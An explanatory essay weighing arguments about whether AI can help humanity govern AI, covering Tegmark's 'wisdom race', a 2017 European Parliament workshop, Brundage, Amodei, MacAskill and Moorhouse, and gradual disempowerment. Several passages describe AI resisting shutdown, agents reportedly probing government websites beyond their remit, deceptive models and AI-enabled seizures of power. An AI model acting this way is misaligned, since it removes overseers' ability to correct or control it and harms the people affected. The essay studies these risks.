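# Can humanity manage advanced AI wisely? The case for planning ahead and the case for AI-amplified intelligence

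## What it would mean to manage advanced AI wisely

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work people usually think requires intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning an experiment. Managing AI includes everything companies, governments and researchers do to steer it, such as testing it, passing laws about it, agreeing on limits and sometimes declining to build it. Writers on the subject make two claims that are in tension. One is that AI can help people solve problems, including those AI itself creates. The other is that AI is so powerful that it leaves little room for trial and error, so societies must plan ahead, and may do damage if they plan badly.

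Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues both for planning ahead and for using AI to amplify human intelligence. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, January 2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Power compounds because each generation of tools helps to design the next. Wisdom has usually lagged behind and caught up by learning from mistakes, which Tegmark thought unsafe for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI. *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, an October 2017 essay carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, returns to the race. It argues that everything people love about civilisation is a product of intelligence, so amplifying human intelligence with AI could help to solve the hardest problems ahead. Tegmark was optimistic "as long as we win the race",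 and most of the later argument is about that condition.

Tegmark borrowed an explanation from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, for why wisdom lags behind technology even though everyone would like it to keep up. People's incentives have led them into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its own conduct alone, even though all would gain by changing together. Tegmark's examples were overfishing, deforestation and global warming. Peer pressure, laws and economic systems have moved societies out of bad equilibria before, and he expected more powerful technology to require stronger incentives of the same sort, which makes the problem one for social science as well as engineering.

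### The Brussels workshop of 2017

In the same month as Tegmark's second essay, the European Parliament held a workshop on whether optimism about AI is rational. STOA, its unit for assessing science and technology, hosted it in Brussels on 19 October 2017 (Boucher, 2018, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*). María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the Parliament, had requested the workshop. The Parliament's research blog billed the opening lecture as an introduction to "rational optimism" (Epthinktank, 2017).

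According to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who gave that lecture, used long-run measures of human wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress and has every reason for optimism about the future in general. He was not troubled by the idea that a machine might destroy people to preserve itself. His remedy, which the statistician Olle Häggström quoted in a January 2019 blog post, was "don't build such stupid systems!"

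Four panellists answered him, and the Parliament published their papers in March 2018 as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), with a Spanish edition, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that AI consists of specialised solutions to particular problems and would never acquire the general intelligence to threaten humanity. He wrote in his paper that talk of an existential threat distracts from the useful work of testing and certifying each safety-critical application, such as the self-driving car.

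Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, defended what he called conditional optimism. In *Scaling Up Humanity*, he argued that AI could benefit people enormously, through faster work, better coordination and more leisure, if they first solve certain technical, ethical and political problems. He assumed those problems were solved so he could examine the benefits closely, and warned that the result was not a prediction.

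Häggström, of Chalmers University in Sweden, saw vast benefits and vast risks in advanced AI. He wrote that a machine that outperforms people across the whole range of intelligence might arrive within decades, within centuries or never. Such a machine could be dangerous even if nobody meant harm, he wrote, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down. He told the workshop that even a small and poorly understood chance of grave harm deserves serious attention.

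In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2018) treated the matter as "sober, rational risk management" rather than a choice between optimism and pessimism. He gave the European Union fifteen recommendations, including a European charter for AI, followed by a global one, and new institutions that respond faster. Given present incentives, he thought it highly unlikely that countries would avoid a race to the bottom in safety standards.

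### Three questions inside the word "optimism"

Some of the disagreement in Brussels came from the word "techno-optimist", which people use for someone who believes that AI will progress fast, that its effects will be good, or that human choices can make them good. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, sets speed aside at the start and uses "optimism" and "pessimism" only for beliefs about consequences. Brundage likewise observed that experts disagree about when human-level AI will come and, separately, about whether it will help or harm.

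An exchange at the workshop shows the problem with conflating how far AI will advance with whether its effects will be good. Pinker and Bentley both dismissed the danger of superintelligence, and seemed pleased to agree. But as Häggström noted in his paper, Bentley denied that such a machine would ever exist, while Pinker denied that it would be dangerous. Rapid progress in AI would therefore be strong evidence against Bentley's view but hardly any against Pinker's. Bentley did have a fallback argument, that advanced AI would develop alongside people and adapt to their needs, much as cats and dogs have. Slow progress doesn't guarantee good effects either. Bentley himself wanted rules to stop AI-targeted news from polarising the public.

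Whether people can influence the outcome is the hardest of the three to settle. Häggström at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms, because he regards both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence. He later accepted one version of it, which is to hold a well-calibrated view of an uncertain future and act on the working assumption that today's choices affect the chances of a good one. He conceded that this assumption could be wrong, since the world may be too chaotic for anyone to tell which actions help. But nobody knows that it is, so he thought it sensible to keep trying.

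By 2024 Häggström had divided this last question further, into two: whether people can solve the technical problem of alignment, which is to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and whether they can decide collectively not to build an AI that could wipe them out. People's beliefs about the answer affect the outcome much more in the second case. A company or state that expects its rivals to press on has less reason to hold back, so pessimism about agreement can bring about the failure people expect. He thinks pessimism about alignment has less of this effect, because researchers would keep working on such a useful and interesting problem anyway.

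His example was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose report *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States to race ahead. Aschenbrenner was hopeful about alignment and pessimistic about any agreement with China, and Häggström called this combination "super dangerous". A reader of the blog objected that China's leaders might sincerely want to avoid catastrophe and still race, because they could permanently lose power by falling a few months behind and because an agreement would be hard to monitor. Häggström replied that China's leaders would face conflicting incentives, and that their choice would depend heavily on how they framed the problem. He rejected Aschenbrenner's certainty that they would race. His reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about monitoring. Trust can be necessary for an agreement and still not be enough to produce one.

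### Four tasks that evidence can test

The image of a race is hard to test because wisdom can't be measured in units. Tegmark also allowed only two results, flourishing for billions of years or extinction, whereas Brundage saw many possible futures between utopia and dystopia. It is more practical to divide wise management into four tasks that leave evidence in the historical record: noticing a danger in time, deciding well about it, acting together, and correcting errors.

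Noticing a danger in time means that someone with the power to act learns of it while there are still options. Metzinger expected that people would discover many of AI's social risks by accident and late. He also pointed out that much leading research had moved into private companies, where outsiders cannot see it. One remedy he took up was a proposal by Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, two scholars of technology governance, to create a "governance coordination committee" for each fast-moving technology, which would collect information, give early warning and serve as an honest broker. The relevant measure is how long the first good evidence of a danger takes to reach someone who can respond.

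Whether people decided well is harder to judge, because the outcome doesn't reliably show how careful they were. It is fair to judge them by what they knew, or could have found out, when they chose. Metzinger borrowed two rules from a policy paper of the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin: expensive precautions against an improbable danger can be justified if enough is at stake, and nobody should be very confident where experts disagree. In her foreword to the collection, Giménez Barbat warned legislators against the opposite mistake of legislating about problems that do not exist. A test of wise management should therefore look for unnecessary precautions as well as missing ones.

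Acting together means that rivals keep to a decision that each has some reason to break. This can fail even when the first two tasks have gone fairly well. Tegmark asked why humanity had not done more about climate change earlier, when ignorance was hardly the main obstacle. Metzinger feared that AI research would move to countries with low safety standards, as companies move profits to tax havens. Pinker was more hopeful about weapons. He said in Brussels that only a madman would build a swarm of robots to attack people by recognising their faces, and that modern engineering needs large teams, which leave no room for madmen. Häggström answered that large teams built the atomic bomb. As his example shows, people who cooperate very well within one project may be making cooperation between rival projects harder.

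Correcting errors means finding out that a rule, a forecast or an AI system was wrong, and changing it soon enough to matter. The chief obstacle is the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Marchant, whom Metzinger quotes, wrote that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. Metzinger concluded that governments must work on making governance itself faster. Bentley, who shared few of Metzinger's worries, similarly argued that a system that keeps learning needs continual retesting, because it can fail a test it once passed. Some harm is irreversible, meaning that a society cannot get back the options it had before. The harder a harm would be to reverse, the more depends on the other three tasks.

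Governance capacity is what a government or other body can notice, decide and enforce with the staff, information, legal powers and time it has. AI may raise that capacity by helping officials read, check, forecast and negotiate, but it also gives them more to govern. Both claims about managing AI depend on the balance between these two effects.

The four tasks measure competence, which is only part of wisdom. Brundage warned that AI could sustain an authoritarian state more resilient than any before it by automating surveillance and the suppression of dissent. Such a state might notice threats early, decide shrewdly, act as one and correct its mistakes, all for the benefit of its rulers. Metzinger thought that by default a very small number of people, together with large corporations and military institutions, would set the values that guide AI. So deciding well also depends on whose interests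 the deciders weigh and who has a say.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

Much of the evidence concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A common measure of their progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. At a 50% success rate, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

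*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond that length. Human control of AI had not obviously kept up with these gains. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, probed United States government websites.

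### What each kind of evidence can show

Pinker's lecture illustrates the limits of one kind of evidence. A long rise in average wellbeing is good reason to think that people often solve their problems. It is much weaker evidence about a rare harm that would end the record, because nobody could graph wellbeing afterwards. The other kinds of evidence have different limits.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
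|---|---|---|
| Formal models of rivalry | What follows from stated assumptions about incentives, and which assumption drives the result | Whether real companies and states fit the assumptions |
| History of earlier technologies | How people noticed, decided and cooperated under real pressure | How closely AI resembles the earlier case |
| Forecasting records | How often forecasters were right, and whether their confidence matched their accuracy | Their skill on distant or unprecedented events |
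| Controlled experiments | Whether AI assistance caused a change in judgement, agreement or research output | Whether the effect lasts, or survives real stakes and real opponents |
| Observed use | What organisations do with AI in ordinary work | What they would have achieved without it |
| Measures of governing speed | How long laws and institutions take while capabilities grow | Whether a fast rule is a good one, or whether anyone obeys it |
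| Events of 2026 | How companies and governments behaved when dangers became concrete | Whether their responses will hold, since one year is short and companies supply much of the account |

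## The argument that AI can amplify human problem-solving

The case for AI-amplified intelligence, which means human problem-solving that AI systems make better or faster, starts from Tegmark's premise that everything people love about civilisation is a product of intelligence. The premise alone doesn't show that AI will help anyone to govern AI. Several more claims have to hold, and people who agree about the premise disagree about the rest. Written out, the argument is:

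1. Intelligence produced most of what people value in civilisation.
2. AI can supply much more intelligence.
3. More intelligence would solve important problems sooner or better.
4. The problems that AI creates are among them.
5. People will apply the extra intelligence to those problems in time, and for good ends.
6. Therefore AI can help people to manage AI wisely.

The essay *Positive visions for AI* quotes a much shorter version of the argument from Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind: "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

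### What intelligence has built

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, states the premise even more strongly than Tegmark. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, he writes that people have used intelligence to raise their standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and would otherwise still be subsistence farmers. He adds that more intelligent individuals do better in almost every part of life, including work, health, learning and resolving conflicts.

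The evidence about individuals supports this argument less than it seems to. Some of the benefit of being clever comes from being cleverer than other people. If ten candidates compete for one promotion, making all ten cleverer will not create a second promotion. Societies also depend on things that cleverness doesn't guarantee, such as trust and a willingness to keep agreements.

People have also used their intelligence to create things that few people want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists new ideas and technologies of the past century, including penicillin, solar power and universal human rights, but also biological weapons, the atomic bomb and fascism. Intelligence therefore looks necessary for most of what people value, but far from sufficient. The argument can continue on that basis, though a great deal depends on what people use the extra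 intelligence for.

### Competence that can be copied

Brundage's *Scaling Up Humanity*, in the collection by Bentley and colleagues, explains why AI might supply so much problem-solving ability. Anyone can copy software and run it faster, whereas competence has mostly belonged to people, who take years to train. AI is a form of competence that people can copy and speed up like other software. Developers can deliver even a slight improvement in a translation program to millions of users at once. People can also, in principle, give a powerful AI system almost any goal, which Brundage sees as a source of both risk and opportunity.

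In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024), describes a possible "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of near-frontier AI systems that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because efficiency was improving tenfold and the supply of computing hardware was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI research effort came to equal human research effort, and each kept growing at these rates for another year, the total would rise about thirteenfold. The rates may not last that long, and discoveries may not increase in proportion to effort.

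Brundage expects three benefits from this kind of competence. The simplest is that people would finish tasks faster, including some they could never finish unaided because human memory and organisation have limits. He thinks science and engineering could advance quickly until they reached the limits of physics.

Better coordination is the most important benefit for governing AI. In coordination problems, such as the bad equilibria Tegmark described, Brundage sees two obstacles to cooperation: nobody can monitor everyone's conduct well enough, and people's intentions are hidden. AI could help monitor conduct by collecting and analysing far more information than human inspectors can, perhaps with small, cheap drones. Governments might then be able to enforce agreements on arms, pollution and cybercrime that are now too easy to break.

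He also thinks that AI could make enforcement more impartial. An analyst at a spy agency might look up a former lover, for example, but engineers could audit the code of an automated system to make sure that no person sees forbidden data. With homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data while they remain scrambled, even the AI would not have access to the originals. These safeguards would limit who reads the data, but they wouldn't settle who chooses the rules or prevent the system from enforcing a partisan law.

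The last benefit Brundage describes is a society of leisure, in which machines do the unwanted work and people spend their time on art, learning, games, children and friends. Earlier leisured classes often lived off slaves, and he hopes automation would allow the same freedom ethically, provided the AI systems do not suffer. He does not settle how people would get their income, but mentions a guaranteed minimum income and a ban on automating some jobs as possibilities.

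### What conditional optimism assumes

Brundage assumes that people have met demanding conditions. They have solved alignment, so AI systems do no harm while learning, do not misread instructions and do not resist human control. They have also prevented an undue concentration of wealth and power, and rival developers have not neglected safety to get ahead. He knows of no reason why these difficulties should be insurmountable. This is a modest claim, since people may still be likely to fail at something that is possible.

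Brundage's assumptions also make his argument harder to apply to managing AI. Better coordination would be most valuable for preventing a reckless race, but he assumes that nobody has raced recklessly. AI can help people meet his conditions only if weaker systems are useful, and safe enough to rely on, before powerful ones arrive. His examples are mildly encouraging, because speech recognition was already saving people time while it still fell short of human performance.

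Andreessen sets no such conditions. He writes that people own and control AI like any other technology, and that a program cannot decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. This misses the danger that Häggström described in Brussels, because a system doesn't need to be alive or have feelings to resist being shut down, or to probe government websites as the OpenAI agents did.

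Andreessen is more persuasive when he asks what evidence would falsify a prediction of catastrophe, although the same question applies to his own prediction that AI will save the world. He also warns that established companies use sincere calls for regulation to shut out competitors. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, which he says left the biggest banks bigger than before. His warning is a good reason to check who writes the rules for AI, but it doesn't show that AI needs no rules.

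### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei is more careful than Andreessen about what intelligence can achieve. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Intelligence can run short of partners in the same way, and Amodei names five things that might hold it back:

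- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-designed AI would not break the law or hurt people to save time.
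- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects these limits to matter most at first, then less as AI finds ways around all of them except physical laws. It might, for example, design laboratory methods that replace some experiments on live animals. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this was too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks were unavoidable.

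That is a fair question about laboratories, but human constraints are different. Some are just delays, such as a form that sits on a desk for a month. Others, such as elections, court hearings and the consent of legislators, exist to keep people in control. An AI system that bypassed those would cause the loss of control that people hoped it would help prevent.

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from biology to politics. He thinks AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries tenfold or more, because a few researchers make most of them, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay is reasonable evidence that more talent would have helped.

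Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance democracy and peace in the way he expects it to advance health. He suggests that it could help judges apply imprecise legal standards consistently, find common ground among citizens, and help people claim public services they are entitled to. He calls these "somewhat vague ideas" that may be unrealistically utopian.

### A rule that takes two years

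Suppose a government takes 6 months to analyze a rule about AI and then 18 months to consult and negotiate. Even if AI made the analysis instant, the rule would still take 18 months instead of 24, because the slower stage would take as long as before.

| What AI speeds up | Analysis (months) | Consultation and negotiation (months) | Total (months) | Overall gain in speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
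| Nothing | 6 | 18 | 24 | 1.0 times |
| Analysis, tenfold | 0.6 | 18 | 18.6 | 1.3 times |
| Negotiation, twofold | 6 | 9 | 15 | 1.6 times |
| Both | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 | 2.5 times |

In general, if analysis takes A months and negotiation N months, and AI speeds them up by factors of a and n, the new total is A/a + N/n. However large a becomes, the total can't fall below N/n. Even instant analysis would leave 18 months of negotiation, so speeding up analysis alone could make the process of producing the rule at most 1.33 times faster. Halving the negotiation time would save more months than making the analysis ten times faster.

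The calculation leaves out two possibilities. Officials could use faster analysis to examine more options in the same six months, and produce a better rule rather than a quicker one. But companies and campaigners would also have AI, and could send in many more submissions. If that lengthened the consultation by 30%, to 23.4 months, it would cancel all the time saved by tenfold faster analysis.

How officials halve the negotiation time also matters. AI could translate documents, summarise thousands of comments and suggest compromises, which would cut delay with little harm. Cutting the time people need to understand a proposal and object to it would be more harmful, because their objections are one way a government discovers its mistakes.

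### Why the order of arrival matters

Now suppose that a dangerous AI capability will appear in 18 months, and that officials begin work on the same rule today without any AI help. If a tool that halves the remaining negotiating time becomes available in month 12, they will finish in month 18, just in time. If the same tool becomes available three months later, in month 15, they will finish six weeks too late.

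MacAskill and Moorhouse base a proposal on this point. They expect that AI capable of doing research will bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which they call an intelligence explosion. Human thought and institutions would not speed up as much. They calculate that if the past century's technology had arrived ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. At that pace, a government that takes 24 months to make a rule would have to cope with 20 years' worth of change while making it, and even the 9.6-month process would span eight years' worth.

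Some people reply that alignment is the only preparation needed. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is misaligned, other preparations will be useless, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work. They think it makes little sense, for example, to search harder by hand for drugs that AI will soon find more easily.

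They give several reasons why other problems can't wait. A group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country before more capable AI existed to stop it, and would then control whatever came next. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power that superintelligence brings to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it will have no reason to share.

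They therefore propose building AI tools now to improve decisions later. These include forecasters, systems that check claims and arguments as people make them, policy advisers, and tutors to keep politicians informed. They also imagine AI delegates that could exchange their clients' secrets in a negotiation, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. This would allow some deals that now fail because each side is afraid to reveal what it would accept.

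The proposal depends on being able to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible because chance plays a large part in which projects attract investment. For instance, researchers could collect the data needed to train a particular skill, and officials could remove procurement rules that would keep a finished tool out of government. Getting a capability a few months earlier might be very valuable if AI were advancing fast.

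In a later essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill adds that a third-party agency could rate AI models on how well they help users form correct beliefs. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy and the usual delay in adopting new technology. Overreliance and underuse could easily happen at once, with companies handing decisions to AI while the governments that oversee them are still waiting for permission to use it.

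This seems the best answer to the difficulty in Brundage's argument, since it explains how weaker AI could help people before more powerful AI arrives. But researchers still have to show in trials that such tools improve decisions, and many of the tools would be just as useful to people who want to cause harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect advanced AI to give ambitious people expert help in playing their opponents off against one another. Having the tools early helps only if people trying to prevent harm benefit more from them than people causing it.

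### Intelligence, wisdom and bad aims

A common objection is that intelligence isn't wisdom. An adviser can tell a minister how to reach a goal, but that doesn't make the goal good or the minister willing to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also increase wisdom, by helping people reason about ethics and foresee the effects of a policy. They admit that leaders may not want this help, and note that officials can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

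The history of voting methods supports the objection. MacAskill writes in an essay for Forethought that researchers have known for decades of voting systems that represent people's wishes better than giving each voter a single choice, but he knows of no major institution that has made significant use of their findings. The reason he gives is that changing how a group decides also changes who has power in it. Better analysis would do little about a problem like this, where the people who could act already have the answer and would lose by using it. AI may help more where leaders sincerely want a good outcome but don't know how to get it. Nobody knows how many AI governance problems are of that kind.

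AI can amplify bad aims as well as good ones. Amodei says that it can help both sides of a conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that competition between AI companies will favour honest models, because users will prefer them. But a propagandist might want a model that is honest with him and deceives everyone else, so the market may supply models like that too.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, keep key resources such as advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. This would put the most powerful AI under the control of governments he trusts more. But it would also give the excluded countries a strong reason to race, and it relies on the leading governments remaining democratic. The essay for Forethought warns that a democracy might not remain one once it no longer needs its citizens' labour.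 MacAskill therefore suggests dividing power within the leading country or coalition, and building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup.

Monitoring raises the same worry more acutely. Brundage acknowledges that governments have a documented record of abusing surveillance, and he proposes audited code and encryption as safeguards. These would work well against a dishonest official in a government that broadly obeyed the law, but much less well against a government that could order engineers to change the code. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the same surveillance could find dissidents as well as bioterrorists.

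The safest use of AI monitoring is probably the narrowest, such as watching weapons sites or data centres under a treaty whose members all inspect one another. This collects much less information about private life, and each party has a reason to complain if another exceeds the terms. But a badly designed agreement could last too long, because AI might keep enforcing it after every party regretted it. MacAskill would give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that people have to decide again whether they want them.

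### When help becomes replacement

The objections so far concern people who use AI badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if nobody intended harm and every AI system did what its owner asked. In their view, governments, markets and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A state that depends on taxes from its workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever its rulers think of them.

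AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A company first uses AI to help its staff, then finds that the AI works better alone and that human checks slow it down. Competitors who drop the checks are faster and cheaper, so even managers who value human judgement feel pressure to drop them too. Young people see less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI will soon have, which leaves fewer people able to do the work or check it. Each of these choices is sensible on its own, and people who resist are at a disadvantage.

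The effects would spread from one system to another. Companies that had grown rich on AI could lobby for laws that favoured it. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens, while having better tools for influencing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain wealthy but have little say in what the economy does, and a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They think the loss could become permanent, and write that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent it.

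Andreessen would reply that people have feared machines for centuries and have ended up with more jobs and higher wages. He argues that even if AI replaced all existing labour, prices would collapse, spending would soar and the new demand would create new work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do those too. They also ask where the money for this spending would come from. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If wages disappeared, most households would have little to spend, however low prices fell, unless they owned a share of the machines or governments redistributed the profits.

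Brundage wanted a society of leisure in which people were free from unwanted work, but on this account their work is one reason governments and companies take notice of them. He warned of a similar problem, that an AI system which seemed to reflect human values might end in cultural stagnation and human enfeeblement. People in a society of leisure would need some other source of power, such as firm legal rights or widely shared ownership, and would be wise to secure it before giving up their work.

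Other writers doubt that the slide is so hard to stop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, which people can and should keep under control, and argues that this doesn't require drastic policies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Accidents, shortages, strikes or new laws might interrupt it and give people a chance to see what they were losing. But an interruption would help only if they still had the skills and political power to change course.

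A public agency can guard against this in its own work by having staff handle some cases without AI each year, recording how often they overrule the AI and whether they were right to, and keeping enough experts to carry on if the AI fails. These steps will slow the agency down, and it has to be willing to pay for the extra time.

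## The argument for planning ahead, and how plans can do harm

Tegmark's case for planning ahead concerns mistakes that people can't undo, unlike an agency's overreliance on AI, which the agency can usually notice and correct. In the 2017 essay that NHPR carried, he wrote that people invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and the seat belt after accidents with cars. He called this "an awful strategy" for technologies that people need to get right the first time. His model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before sending astronauts to the moon.

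### When people can learn from mistakes

Trial and error suited fire and cars because each accident harmed relatively few people, its cause was fairly easy to see, and the survivors could use the lesson. Somebody also needed a reason to act on that lesson. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a scientist who used to work on AI, asks how a society comes to make its technology safe enough, and thinks markets supply safety well when a danger hits customers quickly and visibly. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed in their first year. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied the crashes and built much safer planes.

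Markets do much worse when harm is slow, thinly spread or hard to trace. Refrigerator makers switched from ammonia to CFCs because leaking ammonia killed people, but scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. Governments had to step in even for seat belts, since many car companies long opposed laws requiring them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the cause to a product, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done. Some uses of AI will be more like social media, so societies could be slow to learn even from mistakes they easily survive.

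If a mistake destroys a society, or leaves it permanently under someone else's control, nobody can use the lesson. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a reason to expect more opportunities for such mistakes. Until now, the few people able to make a biological weapon have mostly been highly trained, with good careers to lose, and have rarely wanted to kill strangers. AI could give the same ability to people who do want to. Amodei doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk adds up over millions of users and several years.

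### Twenty chances of a final mistake

Small risks accumulate over repeated deployments. As a made-up example, suppose companies deploy powerful AI systems 20 times, and each deployment has an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of avoiding any such failure is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If precautions cut the risk to 0.5% per deployment, that chance rises to about 90%.

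Now suppose the precautions delay each deployment by six months, for a total of ten years. Assume too that AI would bring equal benefits every year for 100 years, and that a failure would destroy all of them. The extra safety is worth about 24 years of benefits and the delay loses ten, so the precautions are worthwhile. But if people count only the next 30 years, the extra safety is worth about seven years of benefits, which is less than the ten lost to delay, so the precautions are no longer worthwhile.

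The result also depends on the nature of the risk and on what other developers do:

| Assumption | Chance of no failure without precautions | Chance of no failure with precautions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent risks, cut from 2% to 0.5% | 66.8% | 90.5% | 24 |
| Independent risks, cut from 0.1% to 0.025% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 1.5 |
| One flaw shared by all 20 systems, its chance cut from 2% to 0.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 1.5 |
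| Ten of the 20 deployments are by rivals who take no precautions | 66.8% | 77.7% | 11 |
| The precautions do not work | 66.8% | 66.8% | 0 |

If the risk is only 0.1% per deployment, ten years of delay gains only 1.5 years of benefits, so the delay isn't worthwhile. The gain is just as small if the 2% is the chance of a single flaw that all the systems share, because the danger then doesn't grow with each deployment. But people could look for a shared flaw once, before the first deployment, instead of delaying all 20. If that investigation took six months and reduced the chance of a flaw from 2% to 0.5%, it would lose half a year of benefits and gain 1.5 years.

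Some people would also count the welfare of everyone who might ever live. That replaces the 100 years with thousands or millions, so even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash, from millions of earlier crashes, or the way a poker player calculates the odds, from the rules. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude.

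They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements settled the question.

They're right that nobody knows the number. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to either allow a deployment or stop it, and allowing it amounts to treating the risk as acceptably low. The calculation is more useful for showing what officials should try to find out, such as whether the risks are independent, whether the precautions work, and whether rivals will take them too.

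### A century of change in ten years

Planning is also more urgent if AI leaves less time to correct mistakes. That would happen in the intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, which would fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that companies could make their largest training runs 10,000 times larger before running short of electricity and other inputs. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to ten million times more computing power. Even if progress slowed to half its present rate, they think AI could overtake human researchers and then expand the combined research effort of humans and AI a millionfold within a decade.

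They expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up most. For people, trying to keep up would be like living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

This forecast could easily be wrong. Narayanan, presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that they may be wrong, but reply that much of the preparation takes few resources and has to be done before the danger is obvious, just as people have to buy home insurance before they see smoke.

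This is a good argument for modest preparations, such as training officials to use AI or working out in advance what a treaty should contain. Measures that require large sacrifices, such as holding back useful AI systems for years, need more evidence than this argument provides.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for not leaving every problem to superintelligence also give a test for which preparations can wait. Work can be postponed if AI will be able to do it better before anyone needs the result. They put nanotechnology in this group, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in it now. Preparation is urgent if the danger will arrive, or the opportunity to prepare will disappear, before AI can help.

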